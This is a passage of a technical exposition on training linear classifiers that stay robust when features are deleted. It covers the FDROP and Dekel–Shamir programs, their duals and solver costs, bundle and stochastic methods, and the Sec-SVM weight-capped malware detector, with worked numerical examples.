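Globerson and Roweis remark that the λ_ij can be fractional, "so that none of the features has to be completely deleted". This is consistent with the earlier result that the adversary never gains from fractions, because that result assumes an adversary who already knows the weights and can delete the best set of K features. In the dual, the adversary has to commit to its deletions before the learner chooses the weights, so it benefits from using fractions to be unpredictable.

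Suppose there is one training example, two features that both equal the label, no bias, K = 1 and C = 2. If the adversary announces that it will delete feature 1, the learner puts a weight of 1 on feature 2 and none on feature 1, so the loss is zero and the objective is ½. If the adversary instead announces that a fair coin will decide which feature it deletes, the learner has to prepare for both outcomes, so its best weights are (1, 1) and the objective is 1. This is also the value of the original problem, in which the adversary sees the weights first. The dual solution has λ = (½, ½) and β = 2, and the formula for the weights gives 2·(1 − ½) = 1 for each feature.

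The same reading works in general, because any list of fractions between 0 and 1 that add up to K is an average of deletions that each remove exactly K whole features. K features can therefore always be picked at random so that feature j is deleted with probability λ_ij. An adversary who announces these probabilities in advance does as well as one who waits to see the weights. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues describe FDROP as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Randomising is the usual way to play such a game when the opponent moves second.

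The deletion probabilities need not be equal. In the first section's training set, feature 1 equals the label, feature 2 equals one tenth of the label, and there is no bias. With K = 1, the margin left after the worst deletion is the smaller of w_1 and w_2/10, so the classifier needs the weights (1, 10) to keep a margin of 1. The dual solution deletes feature 1 with probability 100/101 and feature 2 with probability 1/101. Because the strong feature is missing about 99% of the time, a large weight on the weak one is worthwhile, but the strong feature still survives often enough to justify a weight of 1.

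In this case the β_i must add up to 101. None of them can exceed C, so m·C must be at least 101. If m·C is smaller, both weights shrink in proportion, to m·C/101 and 10·m·C/101. An ordinary SVM reaches a margin of 1 on the same data once m·C is about 0.99. A value of C that suits an SVM can therefore be far too small for FDROP, so comparing the two methods at the same C may be unfair to FDROP.

Both contributions in this example equal 1 under the trained weights. For an example with β_i above zero, the optimal λ_ij is 1 for every feature whose contribution exceeds z_i and 0 for every feature whose contribution is below it. Only features whose contribution equals z_i can have a fractional λ_ij, which explains the tie here. In a tie, an adversary who knows the weights has several equally good sets of features to delete, and the fractions are the deletion probabilities at which the learner gains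 nothing by moving weight between tied features.

### Why kernels do not carry over

An SVM can learn curved boundaries using a kernel. The SVM's dual problem uses the training examples only through their inner products, x_i·x_k, which are computed by multiplying two examples feature by feature and adding the results. A kernel is a function that returns the inner product two examples would have in a larger set of features. For example, (x_i·x_k)² is the inner product in a space whose features are the products of all pairs of original features. Replacing every inner product with a kernel trains a linear classifier in the larger space without computing the new features.

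The FDROP dual contains different quantities. Expanding ‖w‖² gives, for each pair of examples, the term

β_i·β_k·y_i·y_k·Σ_j (1 − λ_ij)(1 − λ_kj)·x_ij·x_kj.

The sum is an inner product of two partly deleted examples, and it depends on the problem variables λ_ij. It can't be computed from the inner product of the intact examples alone. For example, the inner product of (1, 3) and (1, 1) is 4. Deleting feature 1 from the first vector reduces it to 3, and deleting feature 2 reduces it to 1, but a solver given only the 4 can't determine which deletion reduces it more.

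With a kernel, input features also no longer make separate contributions to the margin. In the space of pairwise products, a 28-by-28-pixel image has 307,720 features, and deleting one pixel sets 784 of them to zero. The damage from deleting two pixels is therefore no longer the sum of the damage from deleting each one. Suppose all three features of an example equal 1 and a classifier's margin is x_1·x_2 + 0.8·x_3. Deleting feature 1 or feature 2 alone lowers the margin by 1, and deleting feature 3 alone lowers it by 0.8. Sorting by these reductions would pick features 1 and 2, but deleting both still lowers the margin by only 1, because deleting either one already makes the product zero. Deleting features 1 and 3 lowers it by 1.8. Without additive contributions, the adversary's problem is not a linear program, so the derivation fails at its first step.

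Globerson and Roweis leave kernels as an open challenge. According to the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, solving jointly for the weights and the deletions would typically give a non-convex problem when the kernel is non-linear, with details that depend on the kernel. However, Teo and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote the chapter, show that worst-case training is convex for any kernel and any collection of transformations. The two statements are compatible because Teo and colleagues treat each damaged copy of an example as a separate fixed point, so the kernel can be evaluated on it as usual and the only unknowns are the classifier's coefficients.

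The drawback is the number of copies. Their dual for a two-class problem needs a variable for every combination of an example and a transformation. For 100 digit images with two deleted pixels, that is about 31 million variables. They avoid listing all the copies by adding only the most harmful one at each step, but that copy is easy to find only when the adversary's problem is easy to solve. Their own test with a non-linear kernel used 20 transformations of handwritten digits, such as small shifts and rotations, which a computer can check one by one, whereas there are too many sets of ten pixels to check that way.

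### How large the program becomes

Most of the variables in FDROP are the v_ij, one for each feature of each example. For the digit classifiers of Globerson and Roweis, with 50 training images of each of two digits, m is 100 and d is 784. In the form given above, the program has the following sizes.

| | SVM | FDROP |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | m + d + 1 | md + 2m + d + 1 |
| Constraints | 2m | 2md + 2m |
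| Variables for the digits | 885 | 79,385 |
| Constraints for the digits | 200 | 157,000 |

FDROP thus has about 90 times as many variables as the SVM on the same small training set. The dual does not help, since it has a variable μ_ij for every feature of every example. Globerson and Roweis solved the program with CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package, and considered it feasible for m and d of around a thousand each, or about a million variables.

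Their estimate relies on the constraints being sparse. Most involve only three variables, z_i, v_ij and w_j, and none involves more than a small multiple of d. According to the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, each step of an interior-point method, a standard type of solver for quadratic programs, needs memory proportional to the square of md and time proportional to its cube. If md is a million, a full table of (md)² numbers would take 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per number. Even the digit problem would need about 49 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 2006. Programs of these sizes are therefore practical only if the solver takes advantage of the many zeros in the constraints.

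With larger training sets, the program soon exceeds a million variables. The full MNIST set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, so md is about 47 million. Teo and colleagues put the number of variables for MNIST at around 10⁷ and call solving such a program "not practical". The spam data set in the 2008 chapter, with 4,000 training emails and 206,908 features, would need about 828 million variables. For that experiment, the chapter replaces the quadratic program with a solver that works directly on the weights.

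For text, the program needs far fewer than md variables v_ij. If the adversary may delete up to K features, z_i is never negative, so a feature with value zero satisfies its constraint with v_ij = 0 and needs no variable. That leaves one v_ij for each distinct word in each email. If the 4,000 emails contained 200 different words each, that would be 800,000 variables instead of 828 million. Adding the weights brings the total to about a million, roughly the size that Globerson and Roweis considered feasible. If the adversary must delete exactly K features, the saving is nearly as large, because all the zero features of one example can share a single variable. The saving is smaller for images, since a large share of their pixels can be non-zero, and there is none for a panel of medical tests in which every result is non-zero.

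## Features of unequal value: the linear program of Dekel and Shamir

FDROP's budget counts features, so deleting a pixel from the empty corner of an image uses as much of the budget as deleting one from the middle of the digit. Dekel and Shamir's model instead gives each feature j a value v_j ≥ 0 and lets the adversary delete any set of features whose values add up to at most a noise limit N. As before, the adversary knows the weights and chooses a set separately for each example. If every value is 1 and N is a whole number K, the adversary may delete up to K features, as in the at-most version of the earlier budget.

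Dekel and colleagues think of a feature's value as its importance to the classification task. In the 2008 conference version, they add that the value can also be the cost of obtaining the feature, such as the price of a medical test. N is then the total price of the tests that one patient may miss.

On either reading, a higher value makes a feature harder to delete, which does not suit every application. A test that costs more than N can never be missing in this model, although an insurer may be most likely to refuse such a test. A spammer has a strong incentive to change the most informative words first. The model fits better when someone protects the important features. For images, Dekel and colleagues suggest using more fault-tolerant sensors for the most important pixels. In their main experiments, they set the values with a heuristic based on how much each feature reveals about the label.

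### A required margin that depends on what survives

Let V(J) be the total value of a set J of features, V the total value of all d features, and P = V − N. Features worth at least P always survive. For every example i and every set J that the adversary may leave intact, the training problem requires

y_i(b + Σ_{j∈J} w_j·x_ij) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ_i,

where ξ_i ≥ 0 is the slack, the amount by which the classifier may fall short on that example. Training minimises the average slack, (1/m)·Σ_i ξ_i, and keeps every weight between −C and C. In this program C is a cap on the weights, not the constant that multiplies the losses in an SVM.

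Suppose a diagnosis uses three tests with values 1, 2 and 4, and N = 3. Then V = 7 and P = 4. The adversary cannot delete the third test but can delete neither, either or both of the other two, so there are four cases.

| Tests deleted | Value left | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 1.75 |
| first | 6 | 1.5 |
| second | 5 | 1.25 |
| first and second | 4 | 1 |

The average slack is at least the fraction of training examples on which the adversary can cause a mistake. If a permitted deletion causes a mistake on an example, the margin left is zero or negative. The required margin is at least 1 because V(J) is at least P, so the slack on that example must be at least 1.

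A constant requirement of 1, as in FDROP, would give the same bound. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary would always do as much damage as it can, but they also want to prepare the classifier for milder damage. They therefore require more confidence when more features survive. They consider it natural for the margin to grow with the number of features if the features are redundant.

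The sliding requirement changes which deletions are worthwhile. Deleting feature j lowers the margin by its contribution c_j = y_i·w_j·x_ij, but it also lowers the required margin by v_j/P. The deletion therefore raises the shortfall only if c_j is greater than v_j/P. If the difference c_j − v_j/P is the feature's *excess*, the slack on example i is

ξ_i = max(0, V/P − y_i(w·x_i + b) + E_i),

where E_i is the largest total excess that the adversary can delete within its limit.

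If each contribution equals v_j/P, a classifier with no bias meets every requirement exactly. In the diagnosis example, these contributions are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If every value is 1 and N = K, each contribution is 1/(d − K) and the intact margin is d/(d − K). As calculated earlier, this is the smallest intact margin that allows a classifier with no bias to have zero loss after K deletions.

The slack is never lower than the worst-case hinge loss for the same permitted deletions, and it can be higher. Suppose five features of value 1 each contribute 0.3, there is no bias, and N = 2. Deleting any two features leaves a margin of 0.9, so the worst-case hinge loss is 0.1. But the program requires a margin of 5/3 on the intact example, where the margin is only 1.5, so the intact example determines the slack, which is 0.167. The two measures are equal whenever the deletion that determines the slack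 uses the whole limit.

### The adversary's knapsack

The program has one constraint for each combination of example and permitted set of deletions, so the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of features. The constraints for a given example together require ξ_i to cover the worst case, so a single constraint containing E_i would be enough.

Finding E_i is a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items to pack without exceeding a weight limit. Here the "weight" of a feature is v_j and the adversary's reward for deleting it is its excess. When all values are equal, the adversary can simply sort the features, but this can fail when the values differ. Suppose N = 3 and P = 10, and only two features have positive excess:

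| Feature | Value | Contribution | Excess | Excess per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

An adversary who deletes features in order of excess per unit of value deletes A and then cannot delete B within its limit. Its total is 0.5, although deleting B alone would give 0.9. The general knapsack problem is NP-hard. Fast methods exist when the values are small whole numbers, but they do not turn the adversary's choice into a linear program of size md.

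Dekel and colleagues therefore allow partial deletions, as in the derivation of FDROP. The relaxed adversary ranks the features by excess per unit of value and deletes them in that order. It stops when no positive excess remains or when it reaches the limit, which may happen partway through a feature. In the example, it deletes all of A and two thirds of B, for a total of 1.1.

At most one feature needs to be partly deleted. If there were two, the adversary could, as with FDROP, shift some of its limit from the one with the lower excess per unit of value to the other, until the first was fully restored or the second fully deleted. (A feature with value 0 uses none of the limit, so the adversary deletes it entirely when its contribution is positive.) Unlike with FDROP, one partly deleted feature can remain, because the values of the fully deleted features need not add up to exactly N.

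### The program of manageable size

Duality now works as it did for FDROP, except that deleting feature j uses up v_j of the limit instead of 1. The previous section used the letter v for the multipliers, but it now stands for feature values, so the multipliers here are u. For one example, take any z ≥ 0 and u_j ≥ 0 with z·v_j + u_j ≥ c_j − v_j/P for every j. If the adversary deletes a fraction α_j of each feature, its total excess is

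Σ_j α_j·(c_j − v_j/P) ≤ z·Σ_j α_j·v_j + Σ_j α_j·u_j ≤ N·z + Σ_j u_j.

By strong duality, the lowest such bound equals the relaxed adversary's total. The complete program is to minimise (1/m)·Σ_i ξ_i over w, b, ξ, z and u, subject to these constraints for every example i and feature j:

- ξ_i ≥ V/P − y_i(w·x_i + b) + N·z_i + Σ_j u_ij
- z_i·v_j + u_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·x_ij − v_j/P
- ξ_i ≥ 0, z_i ≥ 0 and u_ij ≥ 0
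- −C ≤ w_j ≤ C

Dekel and colleagues write the program in an equivalent form, using the surviving features. The program has md + 2m + d + 1 variables, as many as FDROP, and 2md + 3m + 2d constraints, slightly more than FDROP. Because the cap replaces the squared penalty, the objective is also linear. The program is still large for practical data sets, and Dekel and colleagues wrote a specialised interior-point solver for it.

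### How close the relaxation comes

Theorem 1 of Dekel and colleagues compares the small program with the exponential one and has three parts:

- Any solution of the small program satisfies all the constraints of the exponential one, so the optimal value of the small program is an upper bound on that of the other.
- If every v_j is 0 or 1, the two programs have the same optimal value, and the optimal weights of the small program are also optimal for the exponential one.
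- Otherwise, the optimal values differ by at most C, provided that the training examples satisfy ‖x_i‖ ≤ 1.

The first part holds because the relaxed adversary can do everything the true adversary can. The relaxation therefore never underestimates the damage, and the average slack still bounds the fraction of examples that the true adversary can cause to be misclassified.

A small example shows where the two programs differ. It has three features of value 2 each, no bias, and N = 3, so V = 6 and P = 3. The features contribute 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The true adversary can delete only one feature, because two would have a total value of 4, which is over the limit of 3.

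| Deletion | Margin left | Required margin | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| feature 1 | 0.9 | 1.333 | 0.433 |
| feature 1 and half of feature 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

The true slack is 0.433. The relaxed adversary uses the remaining 1 unit of its limit on half of the second feature, which raises the slack to 0.55. In the dual, the lowest bound on the total excess is 0.35, at z = 0.117 with every u_j equal to zero. Adding the intact shortfall of 0.2 gives the same slack of 0.55.

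The third part follows from comparing the relaxed adversary with the true one. If the relaxed adversary gives up its one partial deletion, the features it still deletes form a set that the true adversary may delete. The relaxed adversary's advantage on any example is therefore at most the excess of one feature. That excess is at most C, because no weight exceeds C and no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the average advantage is also at most C.

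This guarantee is more useful when C is smaller. With all weights at zero, every slack equals V/P, so the optimal values of both programs lie between 0 and V/P, and the guarantee is trivial if C is at least V/P. With a cap of C = 0.01, which may be realistic when hundreds of features share the evidence, the difference between the optimal values is negligible compared with the slack of at least 1 that each possible mistake requires. The 2008 version has an additional margin parameter γ and a bound of C/γ. Dividing its weights, bias and slacks by γ gives the later program with the cap C/γ, so the two results agree.

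The second part of the theorem also requires N to be a whole number, a condition that its statement omits but the lemma behind it includes. Halving all the values and the limit in the three-feature example makes every v_j equal to 1 and N equal to 1.5, yet the slacks are still 0.433 and 0.55, because only the ratios between the values and the limit matter.

This also suggests improving the approximation by lowering N when doing so leaves the true adversary's options unchanged. In the original example, the true adversary can delete one feature whether N is 3 or 2. Lowering N to 2 raises P to 4 and reduces the required margin after one deletion to 1, and both adversaries now cause a slack of 0.1. Most of the earlier slack came from the part of the limit that the true adversary could not use. When the features have many different values, their sums come close to almost any limit, so lowering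 N makes less difference.

The relaxation is more troublesome when a feature is worth more than N. In the diagnosis example, the third test has a value of 4 and N is 3, so the true adversary cannot delete it. A classifier that gets its whole margin of 1.75 from this test therefore has zero slack. But the relaxed adversary can delete three quarters of the test, which leaves a margin of 0.44 against a requirement of 1. The slack is then 0.56, so training discourages the classifier from relying on the only test that is always available. Barring the relaxed adversary from deleting any part of a feature with v_j > N fixes this and keeps the program linear. In the example, the slack returns to zero.

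### A cap on every weight

If all features lie between −1 and 1 and no weight exceeds C in absolute value, each deletion lowers the margin by at most C. A classifier with a margin above K·C on an example therefore still classifies it correctly after any K deletions, whatever loss it was trained on. Without a bias, it needs at least 1/C non-zero features to reach a margin of 1, or ten features when C = 0.1.

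Dekel and colleagues chose this cap because L2 and especially L1 penalties can leave a classifier dependent on a few features. The strength of their argument depends on how similar the features are. The table below assumes that feature 1 equals the label and that the classifier has no bias term. For each kind of regularisation, the weights are the smallest that give a margin of 1 when no features are deleted, and the entries are the margins after feature 1 is deleted.

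| Other features | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one exact copy of feature 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one, equal to 0.9 times the label | 0 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| one, equal to 0.1 times the label | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 99, each equal to 0.1 times the label | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The objection to L2 fails when features are exact copies. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved that identical features get identical weights under any strictly convex penalty, which includes L2. Under L1, every split of the weight between the copies is equally good, which is why the first entry is a range. Their proof covers regression with squared loss, but the same reasoning applies to an SVM, because replacing both weights with their average leaves every score unchanged and reduces the sum of squares unless the weights were already equal.

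L2 also does nearly as well as L∞ when the second feature is only slightly weaker. It does badly when the only other feature is much weaker, because it makes each feature's contribution proportional to the square of the feature's size. Enough weak features can make up for this, as the last row shows, although L∞ still leaves almost twice the margin. The case against L1 is stronger because, in this example, it ignores every other feature as soon as feature 1 is slightly better.

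L∞ also has weaknesses, because it evens out the weights rather than the contributions. In the third row, it leaves a margin of only 0.09. FDROP could put a weight of 10 on feature 2, but any cap below 10 prevents this. Multiplying feature 2 by 10 beforehand would make it a copy of feature 1 and remove the problem. The cap therefore makes most sense when the features have similar scales.

A cap is also weaker than a penalty on the largest weight. With two identical features and C = 1, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both satisfy the cap. Dekel and Shamir's program uses both copies because of its worst-case requirement. With v_j = 1 for each and N = 1, it sets both weights to 1, because either copy may have to supply a margin of 1 alone.

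One of Dekel and colleagues' synthetic tests included duplicate features. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped each label with probability 0.2, and added two copies of the label as extra features. Each copy had a value of 10, and every other feature had a value of 1. With one copy missing from the test data, an SVM and the linear program both made no errors. With both copies missing, the SVM's error rate was 47.7%, close to chance, while the linear program's error rate with N = 20 was 22%, slightly above the best achievable rate.

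The SVM scored perfectly after one deletion, as expected if it had split its weight between the copies. It failed after the second because it had put almost no weight on the 20 ordinary features. L2 regularization thus spread the weight over equally good features but not over much weaker ones, which states Dekel and colleagues' objection more accurately. The test does not show how much the cap helped, because the linear program also differs from the SVM in its worst-case loss.

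### Sparsity and security in later work

Dekel and colleagues ended their 2009 paper by recommending future research on the trade-off between robustness and sparsity. The trade-off matters because sparse classifiers, which have few non-zero weights, need less computation to run and are easier to interpret.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, tested the cap on weights more directly. It starts from Drebin, a detector that applies a linear SVM to binary features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The proposed classifier, Sec-SVM, keeps the SVM's hinge loss and L2 penalty and adds an upper and a lower limit on each weight. Sec-SVM does not use a worst-case loss, so comparing it with the ordinary SVM comes closer to isolating the effect of the cap.

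The experiments used 10,000 features and 30,000 training apps, with results averaged over ten runs. The researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps and simulated an attacker who knew the weights. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after the attacker changed two features of each malicious app. For Sec-SVM, the same drop took 15 changes. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so a single change could do about a fifth as much damage to Sec-SVM. The paper describes the improvement as about tenfold, but the increase from 2 changes to 15 is 7.5-fold.

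Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the SVM when there was no attack. The cap caused only a small loss partly because the researchers chose its limits to balance detection against security, with far more weight on detection. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) also reports a loss in a separate implementation, but attributes part of it to training that converged less well.

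In these attacks, the attacker could add features as well as delete them. The most frequent changes were mostly additions against the SVM, but removals against Sec-SVM. The limits chosen for Sec-SVM allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of harmlessness, so adding innocent features achieved less. Discarding every feature that the attacker could remove was a poor alternative, because the resulting classifier did significantly worse even without an attack.

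*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* supports the cap with a short calculation. If features lie between 0 and 1, changing K of them lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most K times the largest one. The cap matters most when K = 1, because the sum is then the largest absolute weight, which L∞ regularisation limits. When K = d, the sum includes all the absolute weights and equals the L1 penalty. The paper presents the link between L∞ regularisation and security as new to the study of adversarial learning, but Dekel and Shamir had used the same regularisation for a similar purpose in 2008.

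Sparsity can help against an attacker who changes many features slightly, because if each feature may move by at most s, the score can drop by at most s times the sum of the absolute weights, which the L1 penalty keeps small. If the attacker is instead limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change, the largest drop is that length times the length of w, which the L2 penalty keeps small. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2016), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, examined these pairings on spam and on malware in PDF files. L∞ regularisation suits attacks that change a few features a lot, while L2 did better against attacks spread over many features. They proposed an "octagonal" penalty, which combines L1 with L∞, as a compromise between security and sparsity.

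Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved a similar-sounding result about training data in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*. An algorithm is stable if changing one training example hardly changes what it learns, and they showed that a sparse algorithm cannot be stable. L1-regularised regression is unstable in this sense, while L2-regularised regression is stable. The theorem does not cover features that disappear after training, so it is not evidence for the cap.

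Sec-SVM can also treat features unequally, by bounding each feature's weight according to how easily an attacker can manipulate that feature, although the experiments used the same pair of bounds for all features. The value v_j affects how much deleting feature j counts toward the adversary's limit, while bounds on the feature's weight directly restrict the damage that the deletion can do. The bounds need no extra variables for each example, but they apply even where the data contain enough other evidence to make a large weight harmless.

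## Training on larger data sets

With m training examples of d features each, FDROP's quadratic program and Dekel and Shamir's linear program both have about md variables. At each step, a general interior-point solver must solve a system of about md linear equations, which takes about (md)³/3 operations by ordinary elimination. With 10,000 training images of 784 pixels each, md is about 7.8 million, so a single step would take about 1.6×10²⁰ operations, or about 5,000 years at a billion operations per second.

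Dekel and colleagues report that even solvers that skip the many zeros in the constraints are not efficient on their program. One alternative is to work with the d weights alone and find the worst deletions by sorting whenever they are needed. The other is to keep all the variables and write a solver for the particular pattern in which they occur.

### The bundle method

For large data sets, the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues' volume minimises FDROP's objective directly over the weights. The formulas below omit the bias, as did the chapter's spam experiment, where including it made the results worse. The objective is ½‖w‖² + C·R(w), where R(w) = Σ_i h_i(w) is the total worst-case hinge loss.

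R is convex, but its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the worst set of features changes or a worst-case loss reaches zero. Standard gradient methods are designed for smooth functions, so the chapter uses subgradients. A subgradient at a point is the slope of a plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it. It equals the ordinary gradient wherever R is smooth, but a kink has many subgradients.

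Sorting makes a subgradient of R cheap to compute. For each example, delete the K features with the largest margin contributions and call the damaged copy x_i′. If the copy's hinge loss is positive, the example adds −y_i·x_i′ to the subgradient, and otherwise it adds nothing. Writing g_t for the sum at the current weights w_t, the plane is

R(w_t) + g_t·(w − w_t).

This plane is also a lower bound on R at all other weights, because it gives at most the loss that the old deletions would cause at the new weights, and the adversary can always cause at least that much loss.

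The bundle method collects these planes. At each step it adds the plane for the current weights, replaces R with the highest of the planes collected so far (or with zero, if that is higher), and minimises the resulting simpler objective. The minimiser becomes the next w. After t steps, this small problem is a quadratic program with only t + 1 constraints:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·ξ, subject to ξ ≥ 0 and ξ ≥ R(w_s) + g_s·(w − w_s) for s = 1, …, t.

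The minimum of the approximation built from the planes is never higher than FDROP's minimum, because the planes never overestimate R. The true objective at w_t is never lower than FDROP's minimum. The method stops when the approximation's minimum and the true objective at w_t differ by less than a chosen precision ε.

The small problem from the section on duality illustrates the steps. It has one training example with two features, both equal to the label. With K = 1 and C = 2, its optimal value is 1.

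| Step | Weights | Feature deleted | New lower bound on R | True objective | Minimum of the small program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 (tie) | 1 − w_2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 − w_1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 (tie) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After the first step, the small program contains only the deletion of feature 1, so its solution puts all the weight on feature 2. The adversary then deletes feature 2, which adds a plane that penalises a low w_1. With both planes, the minimiser is (1, 1) and the bounds meet. The true objective can increase from one step to the next, as it did at the second step, but the lower bound never decreases.

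Smola, Vishwanathan and Le proved in *Bundle Methods for Machine Learning* that the method reaches precision ε in O(1/ε) steps on any convex problem of this kind. Reducing the gap tenfold may therefore take ten times as many steps. In practice, the chapter reports convergence after a few hundred steps at most. Smooth losses need only O(log(1/ε)) steps, but FDROP's loss would not be smooth even if the log loss replaced the hinge loss, because the sum of the K largest contributions has a kink wherever two features tie for the last deletion.

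Each step takes time and memory proportional to md, since it only has to compute the contributions and pick out the K largest for each example. The small program has d weights, but it is easier to solve through its dual, which has only one variable per plane because the optimal w is a weighted sum of the subgradients collected so far. On the spam data, which has 206,908 features, the dual has a few hundred variables, compared with 828 million in FDROP's full program. The method has no step size to tune, and the user chooses only ε in addition to C and K.

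Teo and colleagues' solver, which adds the most harmful copies one at a time, is related to the bundle method. It stores copies of individual examples instead of one plane for the whole training set, and it adds a copy only if its loss is more than ε above the loss from the copies already stored. The known proof gives O(1/ε²) convergence, but Teo and colleagues say this can be improved to O(1/ε).

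### Updating after every example

The bundle method goes through the whole training set before each update to the weights. Teo and colleagues also adapt Pegasos, a stochastic-gradient method for SVMs that updates the weights after every example. The adapted version minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the *average* worst-case loss, which is the same problem as before if λ = 1/(mC).

At step t, the algorithm takes the next example and deletes the K features whose removal most increases the loss, leaving a damaged copy x′. It multiplies the weights by 1 − 1/t and, if the loss on x′ is positive, adds y·x′/(λt). If the weight vector is then longer than √(2/λ), the algorithm shrinks it to that length. All-zero weights have an objective of 1, so the optimal weights must satisfy (λ/2)‖w‖² ≤ 1, and the length limit does not exclude them.

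On the same two-feature problem, λ is ½. The first step deletes feature 1 and moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The second deletes feature 2, halves the weights and adds (1, 0), which gives the optimum, (1, 1). The loss there is zero, so the third step only shrinks the weights, moving them away from the optimum to (⅔, ⅔). The method has no lower bound, so it can't detect that it has reached the optimum.

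After T steps, the average regularised loss over the steps exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most ρ²(1 + log T)/(2λT), where ρ is an upper bound on the length of the gradients. Because the objective is convex, averaging the weights gives a classifier that does at least as well on the same examples. If T covers a whole number of passes through the data, the bound applies to the training objective itself. For a fixed λ, the bound does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger training set does not need more steps for the same precision, beyond those needed for one full pass.

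### A solver that uses the pattern of the constraints

Dekel and colleagues took the other route for their linear program, whose size they had called a "shortcoming" of the approach in 2008.

The interior-point solver relies on the examples being only loosely connected. Each example has d + 2 variables of its own, consisting of one multiplier per feature, one multiplier for the noise limit, and a slack variable. All examples share the d weights and the bias. No constraint contains variables from two different examples, so the examples interact only through the weights and bias. When the equations are grouped by example, their non-zero coefficients form m separate blocks along the diagonal, plus a border for the shared variables, a pattern known as a block arrow.

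It allows the solver to break up the giant system of equations:

1. For each example, solve its own d + 2 equations, leaving the changes in the weights and bias as unknowns.
2. Substitute the results into the remaining equations, which gives d + 1 equations in the d + 1 shared unknowns.
3. Solve these equations.
4. Substitute the answer back to obtain the changes in each example's own variables.

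This needs about (7/3)·md³ operations per step and memory proportional to md². Both now grow linearly with the number of examples, but computation on the order of d³ for each image is still a lot.

The blocks are slow to solve because they contain no zeros to skip. Each example has one long constraint that adds up all its multipliers, and in the equations for a step this constraint links every multiplier to every other. Without it, each block would be an arrow matrix W, with non-zero numbers only on its diagonal and in its last row and column, which can be solved in time proportional to d. The long constraint adds the outer product of a single vector u with itself, so each block has the form W + uuᵀ.

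A standard formula, named after Sherman, Morrison and Woodbury, reduces a system with W + uuᵀ to two systems with W. To solve (W + uuᵀ)z = r, first solve Wp = r and Wq = u. Then

z = p − q·(u·p)/(1 + u·q).

For example, let W have 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with u = (1, 1) and r = (3, 4). Then p = (3, 2) and q = (1, ½), so u·p = 5 and 1 + u·q = 2.5. The formula gives z = (3, 2) − 2·(1, ½) = (1, 1). This is correct because multiplying the full matrix, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), by (1, 1) gives r.

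With this formula, each step takes about 24·md² operations and memory falls to O(md). The table uses the operation counts of Dekel and colleagues for the two structured methods, with m = 10,000, d = 784 and a billion operations per second.

| Solver | Operations per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elimination | (md)³/3 | 5,000 years |
| Separate blocks | (7/3)·md³ | 3 hours |
| Separate blocks with arrow matrices | 24·md² | 2.5 minutes |

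Training time also depends on the number of steps. The best proven bound on that number grows with the square root of the number of constraints, which is about 4,000 here. In practice the number of steps hardly grows with problem size, and Dekel and colleagues consider 100 enough for most problems. At 2.5 minutes each, 100 steps take about four hours.

These figures assume more examples than features. The solver helps when there are many examples but not when there are very many features, because solving the d + 1 shared equations takes a table of about d² numbers and about d³/3 operations. The md² term dominates the d³/3 term only when m is larger than d. The spam data set has 4,000 emails and 206,908 features, so the table alone would take about 340 gigabytes at 8 bytes per number.

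FDROP's quadratic program has a similar structure. The variables z_i, ξ_i and v_ij each belong to one example, and the examples share only the weights and bias. The squared penalty changes only the equations for the weights. The same kind of elimination should therefore work.

### A Perceptron with hidden features

Dekel and colleagues' other algorithm builds on the Perceptron (Rosenblatt, 1958) instead of solving the linear program. The Perceptron processes the training examples one at a time. After each mistake, it adds y·x to the weights, which moves the score for that example toward the correct sign.

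In the modified version, an adversary first hides a set of features with a total value of at most N. The algorithm predicts the label from the visible features and the bias, and then learns the correct label. Its loss is the slack from the linear program, the largest amount by which the margin can fall short of the required V(J)/P. If the loss is zero, nothing changes. Otherwise each visible feature's weight becomes w_j + τ·y·x_j and the bias becomes b + τ·y. The weights of the hidden features stay as they were. Any weight or bias that has left the range from −C to C then goes back to the nearest end of it. The step size is

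τ = C·√((d + 1)/(2m)).

Suppose a diagnosis uses three tests of value 1 each, with N = 1, C = 5 and m = 5,000, so P = 2 and τ = 0.1. The current weights are (2, 1, −5) and the bias is 0. The next patient has the disease (y = +1) and test results (0.6, 0.3, −0.1), which contribute 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the margin. With all tests visible, the margin is 2, which exceeds the required 1.5. Hiding the first test reduces the margin to 0.8, but the required margin is then 1, so the loss is 0.2. Hiding either of the other tests causes no loss.

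| | Before | Change | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of test 1 (hidden) | 2 | none | 2 |
| Weight of test 2 | 1 | +0.03 | 1.03 |
| Weight of test 3 | −5 | −0.01 | −5 |
| Bias | 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

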